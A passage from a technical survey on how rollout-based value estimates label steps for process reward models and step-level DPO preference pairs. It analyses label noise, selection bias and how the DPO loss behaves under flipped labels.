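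Using a larger completer does not remove these errors either. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared Monte Carlo labels with human labels for individual steps. With general-purpose Qwen2.5 completers of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the labels agreed 61.0%, 61.0% and 63.1% of the time, respectively. With a 1.5-billion-parameter completer specialised in mathematics, they agreed 66.5% of the time. Xie, Xu and colleagues also report that the Monte Carlo labels matched human judgments poorly regardless of the number of rollouts.

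To remedy these errors, SCAN drops questions on which the completer's success rate is low. For the remaining questions, it accepts solutions with right answers without checking their steps. In solutions with wrong answers, it treats the last steps before the predicted error as uncertain and gives each a soft label. This label is the success rate from that step divided by the completer's success rate on the whole question, capped at 1. The division is meant to make labels from weak and strong completers comparable.

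The treatment reduced the proportion of noisy labels to 19.1% for the Llama model and 29.4% for the Qwen model, though much of that reduction probably comes from discarding the questions with the worst labels. The best test of the method's benefit compared reward models trained on two sets of 100,000 samples, both also filtered with a larger judge model. The one trained on SCAN's labels scored 60.8 on ProcessBench, against 52.5 for the one trained on ordinary Monte Carlo labels.

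### Counting any success as correct

All three of these labelling studies, SCAN, the noise-aware work and the Qwen comparison below, start from the rule that a step is correct if at least one rollout succeeds. The chance that a step passes is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

With a success rate of only 0.1, a step passes 57% of the time at K = 8. More rollouts make the bias worse:

| Success rate from the step | Passes at K = 8 | Passes at K = 64 |
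|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8% | 47% |
| 0.05 | 34% | 96% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 99.9% |
| 0.3 | 94% | over 99.9% |

As the number of continuations grows without limit, the rule's result depends only on whether the completer can ever reach the right answer. The same is true of the soft value as beta falls to zero, because every step from which success is possible then has a value of 1.

Despite this bias, counting a step as correct if any rollout succeeded worked better than stricter rules in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, from Alibaba's Qwen team, labelled 3 million samples with eight rollouts per step and tried cut-offs from one eighth to seven eighths for the share of successful rollouts. The reward models got worse as the cut-off rose.

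A plausible reason is that completers often fail from correct steps on hard problems. If continuations from a correct step succeed with probability 0.3, a rule that requires four successes out of eight rejects the step 81% of the time, while the any-success rule, which requires only one, rejects it 6% of the time. The any-success rule also accepts more wrong steps. That can be acceptable when each step needs its own label, but the rule doesn't help rank two steps that both pass.

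### Monte Carlo, judge and human labels

Zhang and colleagues also compared three sources of labels. They had a 72-billion-parameter language model judge every step in the same 860,000 samples that they had labelled with rollouts. For human labels they used the public dataset PRM800K, which had 264,000 samples left after they removed overlaps with the test set. They also trained on the Monte Carlo labels from Math-Shepherd.

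The resulting 7-billion-parameter reward models were tested in two ways. In the best-of-8 test, the reward model picks one of eight answers to each question, and the score is the percentage of picks with the right final answer, averaged over seven benchmarks. ProcessBench measures how often the reward model locates the first error in a flawed solution and how often it accepts a correct one. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of these two rates.

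| Source of labels | Samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo (Qwen team) | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Judge model | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

Monte Carlo labels gave the best results for picking right answers and the worst for finding errors. The best-of-8 differences are small, though, and taking the most common of the eight answers scored 66.2, higher than any of the four reward models. The differences on ProcessBench are much larger and depend on difficulty. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school problems, the Qwen team's Monte Carlo labels gave better results than either the judge's labels or the human ones. On the olympiad-level Omni-MATH, the reward model trained on them accepted only 54% of the correct solutions, which is consistent with completers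 failing to reach the right answer from correct steps on hard problems.

Solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning explain part of the split. Both the best-of-8 test and rollouts count them as successes. The Qwen team checked solutions with right answers from their own model by hand and found errors in a substantial share, which grew with problem difficulty. ProcessBench contains 521 such flawed solutions. The reward model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels found the error in 3.8% of them, averaged over four benchmarks, compared with 38.2% for the same base model trained on human labels.

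To combine the cheaper sources, the team kept only samples where the judge and the rollouts agreed on the location of the first error. This left about 40% of the data and gave roughly the same ProcessBench score as the judge's labels on the full set. The filter can't remove an error that both sources share.

### Rollouts that repair the step they score

Xie, Xu and colleagues used a judge model to reduce overestimation. The judge checks each successful rollout for a later step that explicitly corrects the step under evaluation. If there is one, the rollout counts as a failure for the evaluated step. With rollouts from the general-purpose 7-billion-parameter completer, agreement with human labels rose from 61.0% to 68.2% with a 7-billion-parameter judge and to 71.0% with a 14-billion-parameter one. With the completers specialised in mathematics, the smaller judge improved agreement by only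 1 to 3 points.

They then trained reward models on about a million steps. The ProcessBench score rose from 30.4 with ordinary Monte Carlo labels to 44.3 with the corrected ones. It reached 57.4 after three further rounds in which the reward model replaced labels that differed strongly from its own predictions. In one example, a step in a solution treated 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. The reward model trained on ordinary labels gave this step 88.9 out of 100, and the one trained on corrected labels gave it 42.6.

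### From reward models to preference pairs

The three labelling studies tested process reward models, and none trained a policy with DPO on its labels. How far their findings apply to DPO depends on what the policy is for.

If the aim is correct final answers and the policy writes its own rollouts, a low score for a correct step isn't necessarily an error. Even a correct step is of little use to the policy at that point if the policy can't get from it to the right answer. Monte Carlo labels therefore do poorly on ProcessBench partly because it tests whether steps are correct, while the labels estimate whether they are useful to the policy. That part of the result is little evidence of how well DPO would work.

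Using a different completer does not reduce the problem. Suppose the policy succeeds 70% of the time from a correct step and 20% of the time from one with a slip, while a strong completer succeeds 99% and 97% of the time. The completer's success rates still rank the steps correctly, but with eight rollouts from each step, all sixteen will succeed 72% of the time, leaving the pair tied. A weak completer can reverse the order if the correct step starts a method it can't finish and the flawed step belongs to a method it handles well.

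Pairs have an advantage over single labels. Both steps follow the same prefix and are scored with the same completer, so errors about the overall difficulty of the problem tend to cancel. SCAN's division by the success rate on the question is also unnecessary for pairs, since both estimates have the same divisor. Its cap could even do harm, as steps A and B would both get a label of 1 if the completer solved the question half the time. SCAN's advice to match the completer to the question is more useful, because pairs with a clear gap between the estimates come from questions that the completer sometimes solves and sometimes fails.

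Whether to count rollouts that repair an earlier error as failures depends on the goal. A policy that reliably repairs the error still reaches the right answer, so treating the error as fatal understates the step's value. But the repair takes extra tokens, which a final-answer score does not measure. Someone who relies on the intermediate steps would also want a sound step to be preferred to one that needs repair.

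Wrong reasoning that reaches right answers is a more serious problem if the steps themselves matter. If guessing small whole numbers succeeds 80% of the time and starting a proof succeeds 60% of the time, the guess will be labelled as preferred even when the estimates are accurate, and DPO will make guessing more likely. Continued training can then raise the score without improving the reasoning.

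### Errors in the final score

Suppose the checker accepts a wrong ending with probability $f$ and rejects a right one with probability $g$. A true success rate of $p$ then appears as

$$p'=f+p\,(1-f-g)$$

If the error rates are the same for both steps and add up to less than 1, the better step still scores higher, but by a smaller margin. With both error rates at 10%, the values of A and B appear as 0.58 and 0.50, and meeting the previous section's standard of reliability takes 309 rollouts per step instead of 197.

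Error rates that differ between the steps are worse, because they can reverse the pair. Say A's true value is 0.6 and B's is 0.5. If the checker is perfect for endings that follow A but wrongly accepts 30% of the failures that follow B, B's apparent value is 0.65 and it beats A at any large K. Any rate above 20% reverses the pair. This could happen if B leads to vague answers that a lenient judge accepts.

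Model judges are better at accepting correct solutions than at locating errors in flawed ones. In the ProcessBench results that Zhang and colleagues report, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted 91% to 97% of correct solutions. It located the first error in 63% of the flawed solutions to GSM8K problems but only 37% of those to Omni-MATH problems. OpenAI's o1-mini located the first error in 89% and 75%, respectively. Both models date from 2024.

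A program that checks answers against a key avoids these errors only if the key is right. Ding and colleagues found that adding synthetic mathematics problems to their data made the reward model significantly worse, and they suspect that many of those problems were unsolvable or had wrong reference answers. When the key is wrong, a rollout is marked correct only if it reaches the same wrong answer, so steps that lead to that answer get higher estimates.

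Simulated users create a similar problem in conversations. A simulated user who patiently answers every question makes asking look better than it would be with an impatient person. If one candidate asks a question and the other answers directly, the error mainly raises the first candidate's estimated reward, so it doesn't cancel when the two are compared. More rollouts with the same simulated user will reproduce the error.

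### Estimates that go stale

Even an exact value applies only to the completer as it was when the rollouts were sampled. As training changes the policy, the values change too. If the policy improves at finishing solutions from B, B's value might rise from 0.5 to 0.8 while A's rises from 0.6 to 0.7. A stored label of "A over B" would then be wrong, even though it was correct when recorded.

The KL divergence $D$ between the new and old policies over the rest of the output limits how fast this can happen. For scores between 0 and 1, a step's value can change by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$. To guarantee that a gap of 0.1 between two steps doesn't reverse, each value has to move by less than 0.05, which requires a divergence below 0.005 over the entire continuation, a very small change for hundreds of tokens. This bound covers the worst case, though, and most changes to a policy will affect both steps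 in similar ways.

There is little direct evidence on stale values. Liu and colleagues ran a second round for two models, using the policy from the first round as the new reference model. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, one model's score rose from 41.9% to 46.9% after the first round and 50.5% after the second. The other model, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning, rose from 74.5% to 75.4% and then 76.4%. In the second round, its scores rose slightly on two other benchmarks and fell slightly on another two.

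These results are consistent with a benefit from fresh values, but they don't isolate it. The second round also added more training and allowed the policy to move further from the original model. Separating these effects would require running the second round twice, once with new rollouts and once with the old estimates, while keeping everything else the same.

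## Turning two estimates into a preference pair

The simplest way to build a pair is to sample K rollouts from each step and label the step with the higher average as preferred. Steps A and B have true values of 0.6 and 0.5, so their success counts $S_A$ and $S_B$ follow binomial distributions, and the probability of a flip is

$$P(\text{flip})=\sum_{i<j}P(S_A=i)\,P(S_B=j)$$

At K = 8, B wins 25% of the time, A wins 56% of the time, and they tie 18% of the time. If the developers discard the ties, 31% of the remaining pairs are wrong. If they break ties at random, 35% of all pairs are wrong.

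| K | A preferred | Tie | B preferred (flip) | Flips among untied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 56% | 18% | 25% | 31% |
| 16 | 65% | 12% | 23% | 26% |
| 64 | 85% | 4% | 11% | 11% |
| 197 | 97% | 1% | 2% | 2% |

Going from 8 to 16 rollouts mostly turns ties into correct labels and hardly reduces the number of flips. A good approximation for other cases is

$$P(\text{wrong})\approx\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{(\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2)/K}}\right)$$

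where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $\Delta$ is the true gap, and half of the ties count as wrong. The earlier standard of reliability, a true gap of two standard errors, therefore allows about 2% of labels to be wrong.

### Requiring a minimum gap

A common precaution is to keep a pair only if the two averages differ by some minimum amount. For A and B at K = 8, this has the following effect:

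| Minimum gap in successes | Pairs kept | Flips among kept pairs | Rollouts per kept pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 31% | 20 |
| 2 | 49% | 25% | 33 |
| 3 | 24% | 20% | 66 |
| 4 | 10% | 15% | 162 |

The strictest of these rules works poorly for a pair as close as this one. It uses 162 rollouts for each pair it keeps, and 15% of those pairs are wrong. Using 64 rollouts per step and discarding only ties takes 133 rollouts per kept pair, and 11% of those pairs are wrong.

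Filtering works better on a mixed dataset because it removes close pairs at a higher rate than other pairs. Suppose half the pairs are like A and B and the other half have true values of 0.7 and 0.3. Without a minimum gap, 16% of the untied pairs are flips. Requiring a gap of four successes lowers this to 3%, because both kinds of pair become more reliable and the share of close pairs falls from 46% to 18%. However, the filter also discards more than two thirds of the untied pairs.

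But a filter can't distinguish a real gap from one due to chance. Two steps that both have a true value of 0.5 will differ by at least four successes 8% of the time. If nine in ten pairs had these equal values and only one in ten had values of 0.7 and 0.3, about 60% of the pairs that passed the strictest filter would have no real difference. In practice the problem is usually milder, because many steps with equal values almost always succeed or almost always fail, so they rarely show a wide gap.

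### Picking the best and worst of several steps

Many methods sample more than two candidates and pair the one with the highest estimate with the one with the lowest, as Xie, Goyal and colleagues do in their search trees. This favours candidates whose estimates are high or low by chance. If five candidates all have a true value of 0.5, the highest and lowest estimates at K = 8 differ by 0.40 on average. With twenty candidates, the average difference is 0.64.

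Requiring a minimum gap offers less protection when pairs are selected this way. A gap of four successes appears in 8% of pairs of equal steps chosen in advance, but in 39% of pairs made from the highest and lowest estimates among five equal steps.

Statisticians call this effect the winner's curse or the optimiser's curse. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) credits Smith and Winkler with introducing the second name in 2006. The paper is about experiments in which a company tests several versions of a product and adopts the one with the best results. Each version's measurement is unbiased before the choice, but the winner's is too high on average because a version is more likely to win when its error is positive.

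Berman and colleagues separate two errors that are easy to confuse. The first is the winner's estimate minus the winner's true value, and the second is the winner's estimate minus the best option's true value. Subtracting the second from the first gives the regret, which is the true value lost by choosing the wrong option.

With K = 8 and ties broken at random, the higher of the two estimates for A and B averages 0.655. The winner's true value averages only 0.565, because B sometimes wins. The higher estimate therefore overstates the winner's value by 0.09 on average, and the value of A, the better step, by 0.055. The regret, which is the average value lost by not always choosing A, is 0.035.

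In their simulations, Berman and colleagues found that choosing the option with the highest average was best for minimising regret. Correcting the winner's estimate was a separate problem, and the best correction depended on how much the options really differed. A hard preference label records only the order of the two options, so a developer with equally precise estimates has no reason to change the choice of winner. The winner's curse matters once the developer uses the size of the gap between the estimates to filter pairs, decide which prefixes get more rollouts, or weight pairs in training.

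### How much of an estimated advantage is real

Suppose the candidate steps from a prefix have true values with mean $m$ and variance $\tau^2$, and each estimate adds an independent error with variance $s^2$. A natural correction is to move each estimate towards the mean, replacing $\hat{Q}$ with $m+\lambda(\hat{Q}-m)$. The expected squared error of this corrected value is

$$(1-\lambda)^2\tau^2+\lambda^2 s^2$$

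The first term is the cost of shrinking real differences, and the second is the cost of keeping noise. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\lambda=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}$$

This shrinkage factor, $\lambda$, is the variance of the true values divided by the variance of the estimates. If the true values have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, their variance $\tau^2$ is 0.01. The average variance of a single right-or-wrong rollout is then 0.24, so the sampling variance $s^2$ is 0.03 at K = 8 and $\lambda$ is 0.25. On average, a quarter of an estimated advantage is real, so a step that scores 0.2 above the mean is probably only about 0.05 better than the mean. With 64 rollouts, $\lambda$ rises to 0.73. If the true values have a standard deviation of 0.05 instead, $\lambda$ is 0.07 at K = 8.

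A developer can estimate $\tau^2$ from the rollouts. Within each prefix, the averages vary because of both real differences and noise. An unbiased estimate of the noise variance in an observed success rate $\hat{p}$ is $\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/(K-1)$. Subtracting the average noise variance from the average within-prefix variance, over many prefixes, gives an estimate of $\tau^2$.

Pairing the best and worst of several candidates looks better by this calculation than the example with five equal steps suggests. When the true values have a standard deviation of 0.1 and K = 8, two candidates chosen at random are ranked in the wrong order about a third of the time, compared with about 19% for the highest and lowest estimates out of five. Selection exaggerates the gap by a factor of four, but it also finds pairs with larger real gaps.

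Shrinkage never changes the order of two estimates with the same K and the same mean. It can change the order when K differs, which is common in a search tree. Suppose the search has visited one step twice and succeeded both times, and has visited its sibling 16 times and succeeded 12 times. The raw averages are 1 and 0.75. With a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the shrunken values are 0.54 and 0.60, so the sibling is the better choice.

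Another remedy is to choose the pair with one set of rollouts and measure its gap with a new set. Because the selection didn't use the new rollouts, their average gap is an unbiased estimate of the pair's true gap. This requires another 2K rollouts per pair, which is practical if the first stage discards most candidates.

### Searching for decisive tokens

Most methods choose the candidate steps first and then estimate their values. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, instead use the estimates to decide where in a response to form preference pairs. Their method, Pivotal Token Search, supplied the pairs for the first of two rounds of DPO on phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model.

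A solution that GPT-4o wrote to a competition problem illustrates the idea. From the start, the model had a 31% chance of reaching the right answer. The success rate, estimated after every token from 529 continuations, changed by 0.2 or more at only a few tokens. The word "negative" made success much more likely, and an opening "(a" soon afterwards made it less likely again. GPT-4o had given "(a" a probability of only 0.12. If the whole solution were the preferred output, DPO would strongly reinforce this token.

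The search works as follows:

1. Choose a question with a checkable answer that the model solves between 20% and 80% of the time, since decisive tokens are rare on very easy and very hard questions.
2. Take a complete response and estimate the success rate before and after a segment of it, starting with the whole response.
3. If the two rates differ by less than a chosen threshold, leave the segment alone. Otherwise split it in two and repeat the test on each part.
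4. When a segment that passes the threshold is a single token, record it as pivotal.
5. Build a pair from the text before that token, with a token that raises the success rate as the preferred output and one that lowers it as the rejected output.

Splitting saves a great deal of sampling. For a 256-token response with one pivotal token, the search needs about nine estimates instead of 256. The search can miss tokens whose effects cancel, for example when one raises the success rate by 0.3 and a later one in the same segment lowers it by 0.3. Abdin and colleagues note that it finds every pivotal token if the success rate moves almost entirely in one direction over the response, and that it never returns a token that isn't pivotal.

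That last guarantee holds only if the success rates are exact. With 529 rollouts, a spurious change of 0.2 is extremely unlikely. With 64 rollouts, the estimates for two positions with the same true success rate of 0.5 differ by at least 0.2 about 3% of the time, and with eight rollouts, 45% of the time.

Abdin and colleagues recommend storing and reusing the search's estimates for efficiency, but one bad estimate can then make two tokens look pivotal when they are not. Suppose the estimate at one position is 0.3 too high and the others are accurate. The success rate appears to rise over the segment that ends there and fall over the segment that starts there. As the search splits these segments, it narrows each apparent change to a single token, and it records the tokens on either side of the position as pivotal. New rollouts at that position would expose the error before it produced any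 preference pairs.

The alternative tokens need enough rollouts too. Abdin and colleagues take preferred and rejected tokens from rollouts already sampled, and report that this works well. But a token with a probability of 0.12 begins about 63 rollouts out of 529, but only about one out of eight. When K is small, a single ending could decide whether such a token looks good or bad.

Many of the pivotal tokens were not mistakes. In one example, the model could clear an equation's fractions by multiplying both sides by each denominator separately or by cross-multiplying. Both methods are valid, but the model succeeded more often when it cross-multiplied. The pairs therefore teach the model to prefer methods it can carry out reliably.

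The first round of DPO used about 250,000 pairs and raised accuracy on the science benchmark GPQA from 47.3% to 53.6%, and on MATH from 77.1% to 80.5%. A separate run using only the second round's pairs, which were complete responses labelled by GPT-4o, reached 52.4% on GPQA and 77.6% on MATH. These figures are good evidence for the first dataset as a whole but weaker evidence for the search rule, because the two datasets also differ in their prompts, responses and source of labels.

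### Keeping prefixes with mixed outcomes

In *MARGE*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) use values estimated from rollouts to choose prefixes, but not to decide which output is better. They cut one of the model's own solutions at several points and sample eight continuations from each. For each prefix, they pair a continuation that reaches the right answer with one that doesn't. Before training with DPO, they drop prefixes with very high or very low estimated values to reduce noise.

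The label in such a pair is correct about the final answers whenever the checker is, because it doesn't depend on comparing two averages. It doesn't identify which part of the continuation caused the failure, and this is most uncertain where failure is rare. From a prefix with a true value of 0.98, eight rollouts include at least one failure about 15% of the time, and the rejected output is then a one-off error. From a prefix with a value of 0.5, both outcomes appear more than 99% of the time, and there are usually several of each to choose from.

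A filter based on eight rollouts still passes some extreme prefixes. With an upper limit of 0.8, a prefix with a true value of 0.9 would pass 19% of the time.

The choice of solution to cut also affects the outcomes. Gao and colleagues use a correct solution for a question that the model usually fails and an incorrect one for a question it usually solves. They prove that first steps taken from correct solutions have a higher value on average than first steps in general, and that the difference is

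$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V(s_1))}{\mathbb{E}[V(s_1)]}$$

where $V(s_1)$ is the value after the first step. If half of the possible first steps have a value of 0.1 and half have 0.3, the average is 0.2, but a first step from a correct solution has an average value of 0.25. Starting from correct solutions therefore makes successes more common on hard questions, and starting from incorrect ones makes failures more common on easy questions.

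With Qwen2-7B-Instruct, DPO on these pairs reached 59.9% on MATH, against 57.2% for DPO on pairs of complete solutions. DPO on complete solutions did best with a sixteenth as much data as MARGE used, and fell to 51.4% with the same amount. The two methods differ in how they collect data as a whole, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the filter contributed.

### How many candidates to compare

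Sampling more candidates before choosing a pair changes what a model can learn even when the choice is always correct. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) analyse reward models trained on pairs in which the preferred response is the best of N samples. They assume the selection always finds the true best.

In the simplest case, the rejected response is a separate random sample. Write $F(y)$ for the share of the model's responses that are no better than $y$. If no single response is common, the best of N samples is $y$ about $N F(y)^{N-1}$ times as often as a random sample is. The reward that fits the Bradley-Terry model is the logarithm of this ratio, so the gap between two responses is approximately

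$$(N-1)\log\frac{F(y)}{F(y')}$$

The gap depends on the responses' ranks and on N, not on how much better one response is than the other. For a response at the 90th percentile and one at the median, the gap is 0.59 when N is 2 and 4.1 when N is 8, and the fitted probability of preferring the first response rises from 64% to 98%.

Wider gaps make the order easier to learn from a small dataset, but a large N also concentrates the comparisons on the top responses and leaves few between middling ones. Pukdee and colleagues saw both effects on synthetic data. Large N gave the best accuracy with few pairs, but with 131,072 pairs, N = 2 beat N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points. On prompts for a general assistant, 2,048 pairs at N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs at N = 2, although the N = 2 set needed only half as many generated responses. On these prompts, small N caught up with large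 N as the dataset grew but did not overtake it.

With rollouts there is a further cost, because more candidates leave fewer rollouts for each. Take a budget of 40 rollouts per prefix and true values with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and pair the candidates with the highest and lowest averages:

| Candidates | Rollouts each | Average observed gap | Average true gap |
|---|---|---|---|
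| 2 | 20 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 8 | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Sampling five candidates instead of two is worthwhile, but going from five to ten widens only the estimated reward gap, not the true one. A developer who judged the data by its estimated gaps would therefore wrongly choose ten.

The most extreme pairs can also be a poor choice for DPO on complete responses. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) scored up to 200 responses per prompt with a reward model. As the number of samples grew, pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest stopped improving the trained model and often made it worse. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, such pairs gave a length-adjusted win rate of 43.1% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following. Still preferring the highest-scoring response but rejecting one about two standard deviations below the mean score gave 48.1%.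 Pairs with small gaps did much worse, with a win rate of 34.6% when the two responses were about one and two standard deviations above the mean.

Xiao and colleagues suspect overfitting, since the most extreme pairs produced the lowest training loss. Errors in the reward model could also contribute, because the lowest of 200 scores is the most likely to contain an unusually large error. Their scores did not come from rollouts, so the cut-off of two standard deviations may not apply to scores that do.

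### Pairs or scores

Rollouts produce a number for each step, so a developer could train a model to predict those numbers instead of converting them into pairs. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches for reward models. It cites rStar-Math, a 2025 method that uses values from a tree search to pair high-valued steps with low-valued ones, then trains a process reward model on the pairs. According to Lee and colleagues, rStar-Math's developers found that training on pairs gave better mathematical accuracy than predicting the values directly.

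A good reason for using pairs is that much of a step's value depends on the problem. Lee and colleagues write the true reward as

$$r(x,a)=f(x,a)+b(x)$$

where $b(x)$ is the same for every step $a$ from a given prefix $x$. The two steps might have values of 0.95 and 0.85 on an easy problem and 0.15 and 0.05 on a hard one. A model that predicts values has to account for the difference in difficulty, and if it can't do so accurately, the resulting errors can distort its ranking of the steps. Taking the difference removes $b(x)$ entirely.

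Taking differences also discards information. Predicting values worked better in simulations where the model could represent the rewards exactly and informative comparisons within a prefix were rare. Taking differences became the better method as the shared term $b(x)$ grew. In a test on language-model responses, differences gave clearly better selections once each training prompt had at least 64 scored responses.

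Their test with search values is closest to the problem here. They used estimates from eight rollouts on competition mathematics problems to train small scoring networks, which then guided a search on 100 new problems. With a linear network, training on pairs gave 16% accuracy and direct prediction gave 15%. With a slightly larger network, the figures were 13% and 10%. These differences of one and three problems, from a single search run each, are too small to favour either approach.

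The theory of Lee and colleagues also does not fully support the usual practice, because it concerns models that predict the size of each difference, while their search experiment and DPO with hard labels use only its sign. Subtracting one estimate from the other is enough to remove the shared term. Converting the difference to a hard label then discards its size, which is the best available evidence of whether the label is right.

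## What the DPO loss learns from noisy pairs

The gradient of the loss, which sets the direction and size of each training update, determines what the policy learns from a hard label. For DPO, Rafailov and colleagues derive

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-\beta h_\theta)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so the difference in the inner brackets raises the log-probability of the preferred output and lowers that of the rejected output. The factor $\beta$ scales every update. The remaining factor, $\sigma(-\beta h_\theta)$, is a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on how far the policy already agrees with the label. It is 0.5 at the start of training, when the policy equals the reference model. It falls to 0.12 when $\beta h_\theta$ reaches 2 and rises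 to 0.88 when $\beta h_\theta$ is −2, where the policy ranks the pair against its label.

Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of the loss without this weight could make the language model degenerate. The weight concentrates training on the policy's mistakes when labels are correct, but with noisy labels it also emphasises flipped pairs. Suppose step A is better than step B, and the policy has learned to prefer A with a scaled contrast of 2. A correct label for this pair has a weight of 0.12, while a flipped label has a weight of 0.88, over seven times as much. The weight on each remaining flip increases as the policy gets better at ranking steps.

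Online reinforcement learning can push the policy in the same direction as DPO, but it weights the updates differently. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ji, Ma et al., 2025) compares step-level DPO with GRPO, which favours sampled outputs that score above their group's average. When every continuation either wins or loses, the two gradients contain the same difference of log-probabilities and differ only in the weight. (The paper's version of the DPO gradient leaves out the reference model.) In GRPO the weight is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the policy's probability of writing the winning continuation. This weight is small when $p$ is close to 0 or 1, because GRPO trains on the policy's own samples, which then rarely include the less likely continuation. DPO trains on a stored pair in every pass through the data, however unlikely the policy has made the output labelled as preferred.

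### The best contrast under noisy labels

Suppose a program labels steps A and B afresh at every visit, using new rollouts, and records "A over B" with probability $q$. Write $h$ for the log-ratio contrast of A over B. Labels that favour A push $h$ up with weight $\sigma(-\beta h)$, and labels that favour B push it down with weight $\sigma(\beta h)$. The two forces balance when

$$q\,\sigma(-\beta h)=(1-q)\,\sigma(\beta h)$$

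The ratio $\sigma(\beta h)/\sigma(-\beta h)$ equals $e^{\beta h}$, so the best contrast is

$$h^*=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) reaches the same formula by minimising the expected loss. Flipped pairs are the minority when $q$ is above one half, but at the optimum their greater weight exactly offsets their smaller number.

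If the rewards in the formula for the optimal policy were the true values of A and B (0.6 and 0.5), the contrast would be $0.1/\beta$. The table instead gives the contrast that fresh hard labels produce, with ties discarded. The last column assumes $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that generates both steps equally often.

| K | Labels that favour A | $\beta h^*$ | Trained policy's odds of A over B |
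|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.41 | 58 to 1 |
| 8 | 69% | 0.79 | 2,800 to 1 |
| 16 | 74% | 1.1 | about 40,000 to 1 |
| 64 | 89% | 2.1 | hundreds of millions to 1 |

The true values imply odds of 2.7 to 1. Raising K therefore makes the learned preference stronger and more often right, even though the steps' true values are no further apart. Going from 8 to 64 rollouts has the same effect on the target as dividing beta by 2.6. A developer who compares two values of K at the same beta is changing both the accuracy of the labels and the strength of the training.

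A larger beta can correct the contrast for one pair, but no single beta works for all pairs. At K = 8, a beta of 0.79 would bring the contrast between A and B down to 1, which is what the true values require at a beta of 0.1. Two steps with true values of 0.95 and 0.85 also differ by 0.1, yet at K = 8 their scaled contrast is 1.6, twice that of A and B, because success rates near 1 vary less from sample to sample. For true values of 0.7 and 0.3, it is 3.6. With hard labels, the contrast DPO learns depends on how reliably the rollouts separate two steps, which is only loosely related to how much better one of them is.

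At K = 1 the labels happen to follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. If each step gets one rollout and the program discards ties, the probability of "A over B" is

$$\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_A}{1-p_A}-\log\frac{p_B}{1-p_B}\right)$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the true success rates. The implied reward is the logarithm of a step's odds of success. That is a legitimate reward, since it ranks steps correctly, but it stretches differences near 0 and 1.

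For pairs close to a tie, most of each update is noise. At the start of training, the average push towards A has a weight of $q-0.5$, which is 0.19 for A and B at K = 8, while each individual label pushes towards A or B with a weight of 0.5. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) use a related idea to choose prompts. They measure the variance of preference probabilities across pairs of a model's answers to one prompt, and prove that the size of the DPO gradient is at most a constant times the cube root of this variance. On UltraFeedback, a preference dataset for general assistants, training on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance worked better than training on all of them.

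However, their basic theorem cannot hold for fixed hard labels at the first update. The policy then equals the reference model, so its preference probabilities are all one half and their variance is zero, yet each labelled pair still has a weight of 0.5. To select data, they estimate the variance with a separate reward model, and their bound for this case includes extra terms for the mismatch between that model and the policy. The experiment supports the method better than the basic theorem does.

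### Pairs with a single label

Most datasets store one label per pair and reuse it. For that pair alone $q$ is 1 or 0, and the loss is

$$\log\big(1+e^{-\beta h_\theta}\big)$$

The DPO loss on a pair is 0.69 at a scaled contrast of 0, 0.13 at 2 and 0.007 at 5. It keeps falling as the contrast grows but never reaches zero, so no finite contrast minimises it. If the label is flipped, the loss keeps falling as the policy moves towards never writing the better step. Beta affects how fast the contrast grows but doesn't limit it.

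Once the policy agrees with the label, the contrast $h_\theta$ grows more slowly because the gradient weight shrinks roughly as $e^{-\beta h_\theta}$. If the rest of the gradient stays the same size, each further unit of scaled contrast $\beta h_\theta$ takes about 2.7 times as many updates as the last. Stopping after one pass over the data therefore limits the damage from a flipped label.

Similar pairs also limit the contrast. If a model can't distinguish a group of pairs whose labels conflict, they act like repeated labels for a single pair, and their contrast ends up near a finite value that depends on the share of correct labels. This probably describes one pass over a large dataset fairly well. A large network trained for many passes over a small dataset can memorise each label separately, including the flipped ones.

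### Why both probabilities can fall

The loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so many pairs of probabilities give the same loss. Suppose the reference model writes A and B with probability 0.3 each. A policy that writes them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.06 has a contrast of $\log 10$, about 2.3, and so does one that writes them with probabilities 0.03 and 0.003. In the second case, other steps have 97% of the probability, up from 40% under the reference model, and the loss doesn't constrain which steps those are.

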